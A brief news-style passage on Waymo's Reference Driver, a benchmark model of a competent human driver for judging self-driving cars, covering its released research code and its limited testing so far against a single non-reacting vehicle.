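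Waymo says the Reference Driver runs automatically and could evaluate thousands of scenarios. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check the benchmark. So far, Schumann and colleagues have compared the model with people only in encounters with a single other vehicle that does not react to the driver, and they programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation. The model has not yet been tested on how well it represents a competent driver among several cars, cyclists and pedestrians.
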